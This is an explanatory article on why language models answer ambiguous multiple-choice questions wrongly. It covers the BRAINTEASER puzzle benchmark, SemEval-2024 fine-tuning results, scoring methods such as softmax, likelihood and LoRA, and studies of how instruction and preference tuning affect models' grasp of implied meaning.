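# Why fine-tuned language models get ambiguous multiple-choice questions wrong

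## Ambiguous multiple-choice questions and the models trained to answer them

Some multiple-choice questions can be read in two ways, and the more obvious reading leads to a wrong option. Riddles work this way, as do test questions based on hints or ironic remarks. Researchers put such questions to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words, because a model can have all the facts it needs and still answer wrongly by misinterpreting the question.

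The running example in *BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) is a puzzle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. The solver must choose an explanation from four options: his horse's name is Wednesday, he spends the two days in bed, Friday and Saturday are holidays, or "None of the above". The first option is correct.

The literal reading of a question takes its words in their ordinary senses. Here, that makes Wednesday a day of the week, which contradicts the rest of the story because two days after Friday is Sunday. The intended reading is the one that makes the option marked correct the right answer. In this reading, Wednesday is a horse, and the cowboy leaves on Sunday. The answer key is the list of options that a test's authors marked as correct.

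Jiang and colleagues break the puzzle into five premises. The text states three of them, the arrival, the stay and the departure. The solver adds two from common sense, that Wednesday is a weekday and that Sunday comes two days after Friday. The five cannot all be true, and the solver resolves the conflict by dropping only the premise that Wednesday is a weekday.

A distractor is a wrong option written to attract someone who misreads the question. The holidays option is a distractor for a solver who still thinks Wednesday is a day and wants a reason for the delay. A literal distractor is one that would be right if the literal reading were the intended one. Neither the holidays nor the two days in bed is a literal distractor, because neither explains how the cowboy gets from Sunday to Wednesday. Someone who reasons carefully from the literal reading should choose "None of the above".

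### Where the second reading comes from

*A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes eleven types of ambiguity in English. Four broad kinds cover much of the ambiguity in test questions. The first three examples below come from that paper, and the last comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011).

| What is ambiguous | Example | Readings |
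|---|---|---|
| A word | "We finally reached the bank" | a financial institution, or the side of a river |
| Reference | "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney" | "she" is Abby, or "she" is Brittney |
| Sentence structure | "superfluous hair remover" | a remover of superfluous hair, or a hair remover that nobody needs |
| The speaker's intention | "Can you pick me up later?" | a question, or a request |

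Puzzle writers use all of these. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item that asks how to drop a raw egg on a concrete floor without cracking it. The right option is that concrete floors are very hard to crack. The trick depends on the reference of "it", which here means the floor rather than the egg.

Not every trick question is strictly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ambiguity from generality: "aunt" does not have two meanings just because it leaves open which parent's sister she is. Another BRAINTEASER puzzle describes a man who shaves every day but keeps his beard long. The answer is that he is a barber. "Shaves" has only one meaning here, but the sentence leaves out whom he shaves, and most people fill in "himself". Jiang and colleagues' definition covers both the barber and the horse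 because it requires a false default assumption but not a word with two meanings.

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tests ambiguity of intention with 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They cover irony, indirect requests, metaphor and other cases where a speaker means something beyond the literal words. For example, a remark that the kitchen is a bit warm may be a request to open a window, and an option that treats it as a report on the temperature would be a literal distractor. Unlike BRAINTEASER, *PILAPS* has labels, for most kinds of item, that identify the misreading behind each wrong option. In the items on deceit, one label marks options that take the utterance at face value and another marks options that treat it as a polite formula.

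### Two opposite uses of "literal"

Some riddles depend on a letter-level reading, in which a word stands for its own spelling. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues give "What is the capital in France?", with the options F, E, A and "None of the above". The answer is F, the capital letter in "France". Jiang and colleagues give "What part of London is in France?", whose answer is the letter N.

When Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain how they chose wrong options for such riddles, they use "literal meaning" for a word's letters, as opposed to its semantic meaning. Cao and colleagues (2026) call an answer "literal" when it takes an utterance at face value but the speaker meant something else. The literal answer to the France riddle is therefore F in the first sense and Paris in the second. Readers told that models are "too literal" or "not literal enough" have to check which sense applies. Using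 "letter-level" for the first sense avoids this confusion and leaves "literal" for face value.

### From four options to one choice

Models do not all choose in the same way, and the differences matter when the subject is wrong choices.

An encoder, such as BERT or DeBERTa, converts a text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of continuing it. Kelious and Okirim (2024), in *Abdelhak at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, describe how to make one answer a multiple-choice question. They join the question to a single option, with a special marker in front and a separator in between, and run the encoder on the pair. The vector at the front marker serves as a summary of the pair, and a further layer reduces it to a score s_i. Four options take four runs. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

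p_i = exp(s_i) / sum_j exp(s_j)

Scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, and the model chooses the option with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four would not change them. A high p_i therefore means that an option scored higher than the others, but it may still fit the question poorly. In this design the encoder also never processes the options together. The score for "None of the above" comes only from the question and those four words, although whether it is right depends entirely on the other three options.

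Panagiotopoulos and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version. They paired the question with each of the three substantive options, trained the model to output 1 for a right pair and 0 for a wrong one, and took three zeros to mean "None of the above". This version did clearly worse, which they attribute to missing context. In their example about the capital in France, F looks wrong on its own, but the other options, E and A, show that the question is about letters. That explanation fits best when a model processes all the options together. An encoder that scores each pair separately can compare the options only through the softmax and through training.

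The prompt for a generative model usually includes all the options. The model continues the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and evaluators can extract its choice in several ways. The simplest is to let the model write and then look for a label. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses the letter that opens the generated text, with a fallback rule for texts that open some other way. When the model reasons before answering, an item is unusable if the text contains no valid answer. Such rules determine whether a rambling reply is counted as an error or excluded.

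An evaluator with access to the model's next-token probabilities can compare those of A, B, C and D instead of having the model write out an answer. This takes little compute, but *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways it can fail. The model may begin with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or its first token may be "A" used as an ordinary word, as in "A horse can have any name".

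The remaining method ignores the labels and scores the wording of each option. If option i has T tokens x_1 to x_T, its score is the average log-probability of those tokens given the question:

L_i = (1/T) × sum_t log P(x_t | question, x_1 … x_(t−1))

Dividing by T keeps options from scoring lower just because they are long. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) expresses this rule as a geometric mean of the token probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model often do not release these probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by likelihood and closed models by the text they write. A table that includes both open and closed models may therefore combine two different measurements.

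Which wrong option a model seems to favor depends partly on how it is tested. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) scored the same models on 3,202 school questions by label, with all the options in the prompt, and by option text, with only the question in the prompt. It then correlated the probabilities of the wrong options with the shares of students who had picked them. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), the correlation was 0.365 by label and 0.162 by text.

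### Two kinds of fine-tuning

These models are all first pretrained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning is any further training, and the term covers two quite different kinds.

Task fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task the model will be tested on, in this case puzzles with answer options. Each step compares the model's probabilities with the answer key, usually by computing the cross-entropy loss, which for a single question is −log p_c, where c is the correct option. If the correct option, the horse, has a probability of 0.58, the loss is 0.54. At a probability of 0.21, the loss is 1.56. Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. In an encoder, this pushes down each wrong option's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong option gets the strongest push.

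That formula does not include how the question is interpreted. One model may choose the horse based on the double meaning, and another because the horse resembles right answers in the training set. If both give the horse the same probability, they have the same loss.

A generative model's loss sums the same quantity over the tokens of a target text. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained their generative model on texts that each contained an instruction, the question, four numbered options, and the correct number and answer. At test time, the model received text in the same format with the answer left blank, and had to fill it in and add a short explanation.

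The models received little training. Kelious and Okirim trained DeBERTa-v3-base for five passes through the data. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained Mistral-7b, a generative model with seven billion parameters, for 250 steps of two examples each, or roughly one pass through the sentence puzzles they had.

Adjusting seven billion weights takes a lot of memory, so they used low-rank adapters (LoRA). These leave the pretrained weights alone and learn a compact correction to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

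W + (α/r) × B × A

and only the two thin matrices A and B change during training. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million weights, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. The factor α sets how strongly the correction counts against what the model learned in pretraining. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues first compressed the pretrained weights to four bits each, a variant known as QLoRA. They found that low ranks sometimes did slightly better, and they suspect that a smaller correction has less room to memorise a few hundred puzzles.

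Instruction tuning is further training that makes a general model follow requests, without training it on the test task in particular. All the chat models that people use have gone through it, as had ChatGPT, T0 and FlanT5 when Jiang and colleagues tested them, and the eight models that Cao and colleagues evaluated. Jiang and colleagues call such models "instruction-finetuned", so a paper can describe a model as "fine-tuned" even if it never trained on puzzles. A model can also go through both instruction tuning and training on puzzles, one after the other.

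The distinction affects how an error can be explained. A model trained on puzzles may answer wrongly because of quirks in a few hundred training items. That explanation does not apply to an instruction-tuned model, though its pretraining text may have included the puzzle. The two groups also differ in age and size. Most of the puzzle-trained models come from a 2024 competition, and many have fewer than a billion parameters, while the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about general models.

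### BRAINTEASER

That competition used BRAINTEASER, the main test bed for models trained on puzzles. Jiang and colleagues collected more than ten thousand puzzles from public websites such as riddles.com and kept 373 after filtering. Each puzzle comes in three versions, for a total of 627 sentence puzzles and 492 word puzzles (1,119 items).

The trick in a sentence puzzle is an assumption about the situation, as with the cowboy. These puzzles average about 35 tokens, and word puzzles about 11. The word puzzles' creators describe them as depending on the letters of a word, but Panagiotopoulos and colleagues also count puns and homophones among them, such as the little lobster whose grade on a maths test is "sea-plus". A low score on word puzzles is therefore not purely a measure of trouble with spelling.

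The original puzzles were on the open web, so a model might repeat an answer from its pretraining data. To detect this, Jiang and colleagues created two variants of every puzzle. A semantic reconstruction rewords the question and keeps all the options. In the cowboy puzzle, for example, the cowboy "comes into town" and "rides away". A context reconstruction uses the same trick in a new situation with new options. The cowboy becomes a pilot who takes off from Los Angeles on a Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands in Tokyo on Tuesday, in a plane called Tuesday. For the London riddle, the new question is "What part of Korea is in China?", and the answer is the letter A. A rephrasing tool drafted the semantic versions, GPT-4 drafted the context versions, and people corrected both.

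Every item has four options, and the last is always "None of the above". The distractors in the sentence puzzles each overturn one of the harmless premises. In 6% of the questions, another distractor replaces the right answer so that "None of the above" is correct. A model that never chooses that option can still reach about 94% accuracy.

Three annotators checked a random sample of 102 items. They judged 99% of the original questions and answers valid, and found that all of the semantic reconstructions and 97% of the context reconstructions kept the reasoning of the original. But when Panagiotopoulos and colleagues reviewed their own models' mistakes, they reported that some rewordings used an inexact synonym that changed the question's meaning, while the answer key stayed the same. They give no count, so it is hard to say how many of the errors recorded on the benchmark have this cause,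 though some probably do.

The benchmark measures instance accuracy, the share of individual items a model answers correctly, and group accuracy, the share of puzzles for which it answers the original and both variants correctly. A model with 80% instance accuracy could have a group accuracy between 40%, if its errors all fall on different puzzles, and 80%, if they fall on the same ones. When Jiang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it answered 62.7% of the sentence items and 39.7% of the groups correctly. If its errors had been independent across the three versions, its group accuracy would have been about 24%, so ChatGPT was more consistent than its instance accuracy alone would suggest, but far from fully consistent. Random guessing gets about 25% of items and under 2% of groups.

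Human accuracy is about 92% on both types of puzzle, and 89% to 90% when scored by group. This baseline comes from only three annotators, all with a background in computer science, who answered 102 items and were told to think outside the box. The published percentages are consistent with 18 sentence puzzles and 16 word puzzles, each in three versions. Having options to choose from also helped people a great deal. When they had to write their own answers to 30 of the context reconstructions, they averaged 2.64 points out of 5, practically the same as ChatGPT's 2.62.

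The original benchmark had no training data. In *SemEval-2024 Task 9*, Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024) split its items so that competing teams could train on some and be tested on the rest. The competition was part of SemEval, a series of shared tests in language processing.

| Items | Sentence puzzles | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 507 | 396 |
| Development (part of the training items) | 120 | 96 |
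| Test | 120 | 96 |

The organisers' table lists 120 word puzzles in the test set, which looks like an error. Subtracting 396 from 492 leaves 96, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues also count 96, and the gaps between leaderboard scores fit a test set of 96. The development items come from the training set, so if a model trained on the full set, its development score doesn't measure performance on unseen puzzles.

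The test sets are also small, with 40 sentence puzzles and 32 word puzzles, each in three versions. Solving one more puzzle in all three versions raises group accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for sentence puzzles and 3.1 for word puzzles. The human baseline comes from a sample of the whole benchmark, not from these test items, so a gap of a few points between a trained model and people is hard to interpret.

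## What fine-tuning on puzzles improves and what it leaves wrong

Training on a few hundred puzzles makes a model much better at new puzzles of the same kind. Models differ in how much of this improvement they keep when the same trick appears in a new situation, and some small models keep little of it. Most of the evidence comes from the SemEval competition, whose final round ran in January 2024, so the scores are for models that are now old.

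### The competition

Teams could use any method. Jiang and colleagues counted 182 participants, and the final leaderboards have 48 entries for sentence puzzles and 37 for word puzzles. Of the 28 teams that wrote papers about their systems, about 60% fine-tuned a model on the puzzles and 65% prompted one without changing its weights, so some did both.

The best entries scored 98.3% on sentence puzzles and 99.0% on word puzzles. Eight entries beat the human baseline of 92% on sentence puzzles, and nine did so on word puzzles. Among the teams that described their systems, fine-tuned models came first, third and fifth on sentence puzzles, but prompted models took all top five places on word puzzles. Jiang and colleagues think small models can adapt what they learned about language in pretraining to sentence puzzles, but that word puzzles require attention to the letters of a word, which is too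 far from anything the models learned in pretraining.

They also warn against reading too much into the top scores. With 120 test items and dozens of systems, some systems will score very well by luck, and each team could submit three times and keep its best result. They expect most of the tricks in the test puzzles to appear in the training puzzles too, which helps models trained on those puzzles.

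Another problem with the usual comparison is that ChatGPT's scores of 62.7% and 53.5% come from the whole benchmark, not the test set alone. GPT-4, also without training on the puzzles, correctly answered 73.6% of all the word puzzles but 85.4% of those in the test set. The word puzzles in the test set were therefore easier than the rest, at least for GPT-4, which probably explains part of the apparent gain over ChatGPT.

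### Scores before and after training

Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained the widest range of models in a single study. The table shows each model's best overall result on the test items, in percent. "Groups" means group accuracy.

| Model | Sentence items | Sentence groups | Word items | Word groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 72.5 | 85.4 | 71.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.0 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 37.5 |
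| Llama 2 (7B or 13B) | 69.2 | 47.5 | 37.9 | 3.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.7 | 43.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 71.7 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3, prior training on Tasksource | 76.7 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 28.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 70.8 | 55.0 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, prior training on WinoGrande | 78.4 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 31.2 |
| BERT | 65.8 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 31.2 |

Mistral-7B did best. It matched the 85.4% that GPT-4 scored without fine-tuning on the same word puzzles, and got five fewer sentence puzzles right. That is a large effect from about 500 training examples for a model of its size, but the table has no score for Mistral before fine-tuning.

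*RiddleMasters at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Take and Tran, 2024) compares Mistral-7B's scores on the same items before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the scores depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt that listed all four options, the model got 25.0% on sentence puzzles and 6.2% on word puzzles. The 6.2% is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. A second prompt left out "None of the above", and that option counted as chosen if the model picked none of the other three. With this prompt, the model got 45.0% on sentence puzzles and 62.5% on word puzzles. After fine-tuning, it got 79.2% and 84.4%.

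Training raised the model's score by 34 points on sentence puzzles and 22 on word puzzles, compared with the untrained model using the better prompt. The gains over the worse prompt were 54 and 78 points, but much of that came from the model learning to answer in the required form. Switching between the same two prompts also raised GPT-4's score on word puzzles from 60.4% to 90.6%. The higher-scoring prompt has a built-in advantage there, since "None of the above" is never the right answer in the word-puzzle test set.

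Llama 2 scored 37.9% on word puzzles, only slightly above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three substantive options, so it learned almost nothing about them. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues conclude that it could not reason through the questions, which is doubtful because they trained it for only 250 steps of one example each. It processed at most half of the sentence puzzles and under two thirds of the word puzzles, while Mistral had twice as many examples. They also attribute Phi-2's low scores partly to its lack of instruction tuning, but this is doubtful because the Mistral version they used, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model without instruction tuning too.

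Earlier training had its most striking effect on RoBERTa-large. The model got 61 of the 96 word puzzles right when it had first been trained on WinoGrande, compared with 31 when it had not. WinoGrande is a large set of sentences in which the solver has to work out which of two things a blank refers to. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues infer that training on it teaches a kind of reasoning that word puzzles need.

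Another possible explanation is that the RoBERTa-large run on word puzzles simply failed. Its score of 32.3% is about what guessing among three options would give, and plain BERT, an older and smaller model, got 54.2%. The run consisted of about 75 updates, and earlier training on any multiple-choice task might have been enough to stabilise it. Other prior training did not help with word puzzles. DeBERTa went from 68.7% to 66.6% with Tasksource, a collection of more than 600 tasks, and BERT fell from 54.2% to 48.9% after training on a commonsense dataset. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether WinoGrande has a special effect, but the study has only one run for each model.

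### When the trick moves to a new situation

One word puzzle is "What kind of nut has no shell?", and the answer is a doughnut. Its semantic reconstruction is "Which nut doesn't have a shell?", with the same options. Its context reconstruction is about which type of bell doesn't make a sound, and the answer is a bluebell. Someone who has only learned to associate "doughnut" with nuts and shells can solve the first two, but understanding that the last part of a compound word need not name what the thing is would let them solve all three.

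The DeBERTa model with Tasksource training looks like the second solver. It got 26 of the 32 original word puzzles right (81.2%) and 25 of the rewordings (78.1%), but only 13 of the context reconstructions (40.6%). It solved two more originals than the DeBERTa without that training, but five fewer context reconstructions.

Group accuracy allows a more direct check of whether a model has learned how to read a certain kind of question. If it has, then when it solves the original question and its rewording, it should be more likely to solve a question that uses the same trick in a new situation. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

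| Model | Context version solved when the model solved both others | Context version solved when it missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23 of 26 | 2 of 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 14 of 21 | 4 of 11 |
| RoBERTa-large with WinoGrande | 10 of 20 | 6 of 12 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with Tasksource | 9 of 23 | 4 of 9 |

For Mistral, and less clearly for plain DeBERTa, success on the first two versions of a puzzle goes with success on the third, but this isn't true of the two models with prior training. Those two models' right answers on the originals seem to depend on the wording of the puzzles rather than on a method they can use elsewhere. The counts are small, and the context versions have new distractors that could be harder. But difficulty alone can't explain the result, since Mistral solved 25 of the same 32 context versions and people do about equally well on all three kinds.

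Tasksource may have contributed to this pattern if it contains some of the riddles in BRAINTEASER. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues mention that it includes most of a group of datasets to which RiddleSense, a collection of riddles, belongs. RiddleSense and BRAINTEASER's original puzzles both come from public websites. If the DeBERTa model had already trained on some of the same riddles, it would do better on the originals and rewordings but not on the context versions, which is what happened. The study did not check for shared riddles.

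Accuracy drops much less on sentence puzzles than on word puzzles. The same DeBERTa model fell from 80.0% on originals to 72.5% on context reconstructions, and the Mistral model in the table rose from 80.0% to 85.0%. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think the longer text of a sentence puzzle makes its trick easier to recognise. Word puzzles are so short that changing the situation replaces most of the words a model could have learned to respond to.

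Jiang and colleagues found similar drops across the competition. Nearly every entry had a lower group accuracy than its accuracy on the original puzzles, by up to 27.5 points on sentence puzzles and 34.4 on word puzzles. They take the gap as a sign that fine-tuned models still learn shortcuts. But part of the gap comes from how group accuracy is calculated, since it cannot exceed accuracy on the hardest version and stray errors lower it further. Small fine-tuned models had the smallest losses on the context versions of sentence puzzles and the largest on those of word puzzles, so what they learn transfers better in sentence puzzles than in word puzzles.

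### How far the adapters moved the models

The scores give little support to the idea that a low adapter rank helps by limiting memorisation. The best model that Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained on word puzzles had a rank of 16, but it solved only two more items than the model with a rank of 128 (82 against 80). A model with a rank of 64 and an α of 64 solved 69, so scores did not rise or fall steadily with rank.

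The ratio α/r, which scales the adapter's correction, had a clearer effect, at least on Llama 2. With a rank of 64, the 7B model scored 30.8% on sentence puzzles at α = 32, 63.3% at α = 64 and 69.2% at α = 128. At α = 32, there was no puzzle for which it got all three versions right. The 250 small training steps more likely changed the model too little than made it memorise too much, since memorisation should have made scores fall as the correction got stronger. A larger multiplier would have partly made up for the small change.

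### One encoder, three scores

Kelious and Okirim won the sentence-puzzle competition with DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 184 million parameters, which answered 118 of 120 items correctly (98.3%). Panagiotopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained encoder and got 86 right (71.7%). Farokh and Zeinali (2024), in *ALF at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, got 105 right with it (87.5%). The choice of model therefore can't explain the differences between these scores.

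Extra data accounts for some of the improvement. Farokh and Zeinali trained a Flan-T5 model on BRAINTEASER alone and together with each of six other datasets. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, splitting the training puzzles into five parts and holding out each in turn, with all three versions of a puzzle kept in the same part.

| Added dataset | Added items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
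| None | 0 | 75.5 |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 3,510 | 81.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 9,741 | 79.7 |
| PIQA (physical knowledge) | 16,113 | 79.5 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33,410 | 80.0 |
| HellaSWAG (likely continuations) | 39,905 | 78.5 |
| SWAG (likely continuations) | 73,456 | 76.5 |

The smallest dataset helped most and the largest helped least, so similarity to the test puzzles mattered more than quantity. Farokh and Zeinali point out that RiddleSense and BRAINTEASER both come from public websites. They don't report checking for riddles that appear in both, and a few shared riddles could produce some of the gain. Extra data could explain why their DeBERTa did better than the one Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained. It doesn't explain why Kelious and Okirim's winning DeBERTa did better still, because they don't mention any extra data.

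Answers copied from the web cannot explain the winning score either. The model got 38 of the 40 context reconstructions right, and the benchmark's creators wrote those as new puzzles. Tricks that appear in both the training and test puzzles could help on these items too, but every team had the same training puzzles.

The remaining explanations are the training procedure and luck. Kelious and Okirim used five passes and a learning rate of 0.00005, while Panagiotopoulos and colleagues used three passes and 0.00003. But the winning team's model got only 59 of 96 word puzzles right, seven fewer than the other team's DeBERTa, so its procedure was not better in general. Farokh and Zeinali found that the random starting values of the final layer alone caused large differences between runs, so they averaged three runs in cross-validation. They were less cautious with their test scores, picking the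 best checkpoint after the organisers had released the answers. That checkpoint scored 93.3%, while the larger DeBERTa they had submitted scored 90.0%. A score of 98.3% from one run doesn't show what the same procedure would score on average.

Some of the errors that remained in the stronger models involved arithmetic rather than misreading. Farokh and Zeinali compared their best DeBERTa with Unified-QA, a text-generating model that is given all four options at once. DeBERTa made 8 errors and Unified-QA made 11, mostly on the same puzzles. Of six questions that both tended to get wrong, three depended on arithmetic, and a model can miscount even when it understands the question. Such puzzles are common in BRAINTEASER. One asks how long three pills last if you take one every half hour. The answer is an hour, because you take the first pill at the start.

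Some teams used the training puzzles without changing any weights. One of them, HW-TSC, turned to this approach after fine-tuning Mixtral and getting poor results. According to Jiang and colleagues, it put more than 20 difficult training puzzles into a prompt for GPT-4 and combined several answers. It scored 96.7% on sentence puzzles and 96.9% on word puzzles, and no other team that described its system did as well on both.

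### Which general training helps with implied meaning

Most people use general models that were never trained on a set of puzzles, so the relevant question is whether instruction tuning makes a model better at working out what a speaker means.

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with implicatures, remarks that convey something other than their literal meaning. For example, Esther asks whether Juan is coming to her party, and he replies that he has to work. Two continuations followed, one saying he means yes and the other no, and the model's answer was the one it assigned the higher probability. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, the researchers used the written answer. The test had 600 such exchanges, each in six different prompts. People averaged 86.2%.

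Ruis and colleagues divided the models into four groups by training. The scores are for prompts without worked examples.

| Training | Accuracy of the best version of each model (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 51.3 to 61.0 |
| Further training on conversations | 53.4 |
| One instruction for each dataset | 55.6 and 60.8 |
| A separate instruction for each example | 60.2 to 81.8 |

Training on conversations gave almost no benefit, although implicatures are common in conversation. Training on many datasets with one instruction for each didn't help much either. Only the models trained with a new instruction for every example did clearly better, and GPT-4 was the best of them. When given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the human average.

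This comparison is weak because the successful models differ from the others in many ways, and their makers kept most of the details secret. The closest thing to a controlled test compares a Cohere model with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Without examples, the original scored 58.5% and the tuned version 60.2%, which is practically the same. With five examples, the scores were 65.1% and 75.4%. Ruis and colleagues found that the tuned model improved just as much when the examples had random labels, so the examples mainly helped by showing what form the answer should take. Instruction tuning does seem to help, but the ability appears only when examples make the task clear.

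*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test without examples on newer models that had only been pretrained. OLMo-2 models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, about as well as most of the instruction-tuned models in the earlier study. Even a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%, higher than GPT-3 with 175 billion. So pretraining can teach much of this ability, though the test had been public for years and some of its exchanges may have been in the newer models' pretraining text.

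Yu and colleagues also compared the stages of training within the same model families. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers. Then comes preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a better answer W and a worse answer L is

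−log σ(β × [ψ(W) − ψ(L)]), where ψ(G) = log(P_new(G) / P_old(G))

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of an answer under the model before and during this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when W gains more probability than L, relative to their starting probabilities. The constant β controls how close the model has to stay to its old version.

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short exchanges, each with two possible replies, and kept the 650 that all three annotators approved. Adding a copy of each with the replies swapped gave 1,300 items. For example, a colleague who is asked about going to the gym might say "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" or say yes and give a reason. The model had to explain what the speaker intended and why the speaker might prefer one reply to the other, and GPT-4.1 graded the explanation.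 Pretrained models of seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more.

In direct comparisons, the supervised-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model beat the pretrained version 73.1% of the time, and the preference-tuned version beat the supervised one 80.2% of the time. For the largest OLMo-2 model, the pretrained version beat the supervised one 56.7% to 43.2%, but the preference-tuned version was far ahead of both. Human graders largely agreed with GPT-4.1. Still, the test rewards clear and complete explanations, which both kinds of tuning train models to write, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the interpretation.

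Fine-tuning had a less favourable effect on a narrower test of how models interpret "some". In ordinary conversation, "some students passed" suggests that not all did, though the sentence is also true if they all passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often models interpreted "some" as "some but not all" when they answered directly. In the OLMo-3 family, the share fell from 75.6% after pretraining to 39.7% after supervised tuning on written reasoning. In Tülu-3, preference tuning cut it from 46.2% to 14.1%. Yu and colleagues had found that preference tuning on the Tülu 3 recipe improved models' explanations of what speakers mean, so the same kind of training can make a model better at explaining implied meanings but less likely to assume them.

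The literal shift does not always happen. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the pretrained OLMo-3, left the share at 78.2%. Training on another model's written reasoning raised a Qwen model's share from 41.0% to 85.9%. You therefore cannot predict which meaning of an ambiguous word a model will favor just from knowing that it was instruction-tuned.

### Training directly on implied meaning

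Developers can also fine-tune models on tasks that involve implied meaning, where the form of the training answers matters a great deal. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. Some versions learned to give only the label, while others learned to write a short piece of reasoning before the label. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers of each kind that are correct with the share of the true cases of that kind that it finds. They are averaged over yes and no and over three test sets.

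| Model | Before training | Labels only | Reasoning and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 |

Fine-tuning on labels alone made the Llama model worse and left Qwen about where it was. Adding reasoning to the training text improved Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and Gemma matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been fine-tuned this way. A loss on the label alone rewards the right choice however the model arrives at it, and including the reasoning makes the loss cover the interpretation too. Scores collapsed when Sravanthi and colleagues replaced the reasoning with reasoning for the wrong answer, so its content mattered. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the original reasoning, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model.

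*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which preference tuning did better than supervised tuning on such tasks. Sravanthi and colleagues confirmed this for models trained on labels alone. When the training also included reasoning, supervised tuning did better than preference tuning for two of the three models, and adding reasoning to preference tuning made Gemma slightly worse.

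Training on reasoning transferred to other tasks, though unevenly. On three tests of inference that included figurative sentences, Gemma averaged 59.0 before training, 57.3 after training on labels and 62.3 after training on reasoning. The scores differed much more on a test of what expressions refer to, at 15.8, 4.3 and 69.3 respectively. The label-trained model scored so low there that it had probably stopped giving usable answers to anything but yes-or-no questions. If so, much of the apparent transfer comes from the reasoning-trained model still being able to follow a new task.

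Transfer is weaker when the training and test formats differ. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on Arabic poems, proverbs or cultural facts with open-ended answers, then tested them on two-option questions. Training on about 1,000 poems raised accuracy on idioms by 2.33 points on average, the only reliable gain across the four models. Training on general Arabic language questions did not have this effect, so the gain seems to come from the figurative content.

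Training on 800 proverbs did not reliably improve even the interpretation of proverbs. Two models stayed the same, one gained about two points and one lost about two. Training on BRAINTEASER raised scores by 20 or 30 points, but there the training and test questions had the same format and the same style of distractor. The languages and models also differed, and two of the Arabic models already scored about 90%, which left them little room to improve. Still, the contrast makes it likely that the puzzle-trained models improved partly by learning how the BRAINTEASER test works.

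Fine-tuning also had side effects. After training on cultural facts, the two models designed for Arabic lost 3.7 and 3.0 points on proverbs. *Pragmatic Theories* mentions the general risk that training on one task damages performance on earlier ones, known as catastrophic forgetting. In the SemEval competition, one team found that mixing sentence and word puzzles in a single training set lowered accuracy, but another reported that its seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model got better at other commonsense tests after training on the puzzles.

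*PragReST* (2026) tries to avoid the need for outside data by training a model on reasoning it generates itself. Part of this reasoning is counterfactual, about what would follow if something had been different. Training with this reasoning did better than matched training without it, and particularly reduced errors in which the model took a remark literally or missed the speaker's intention.

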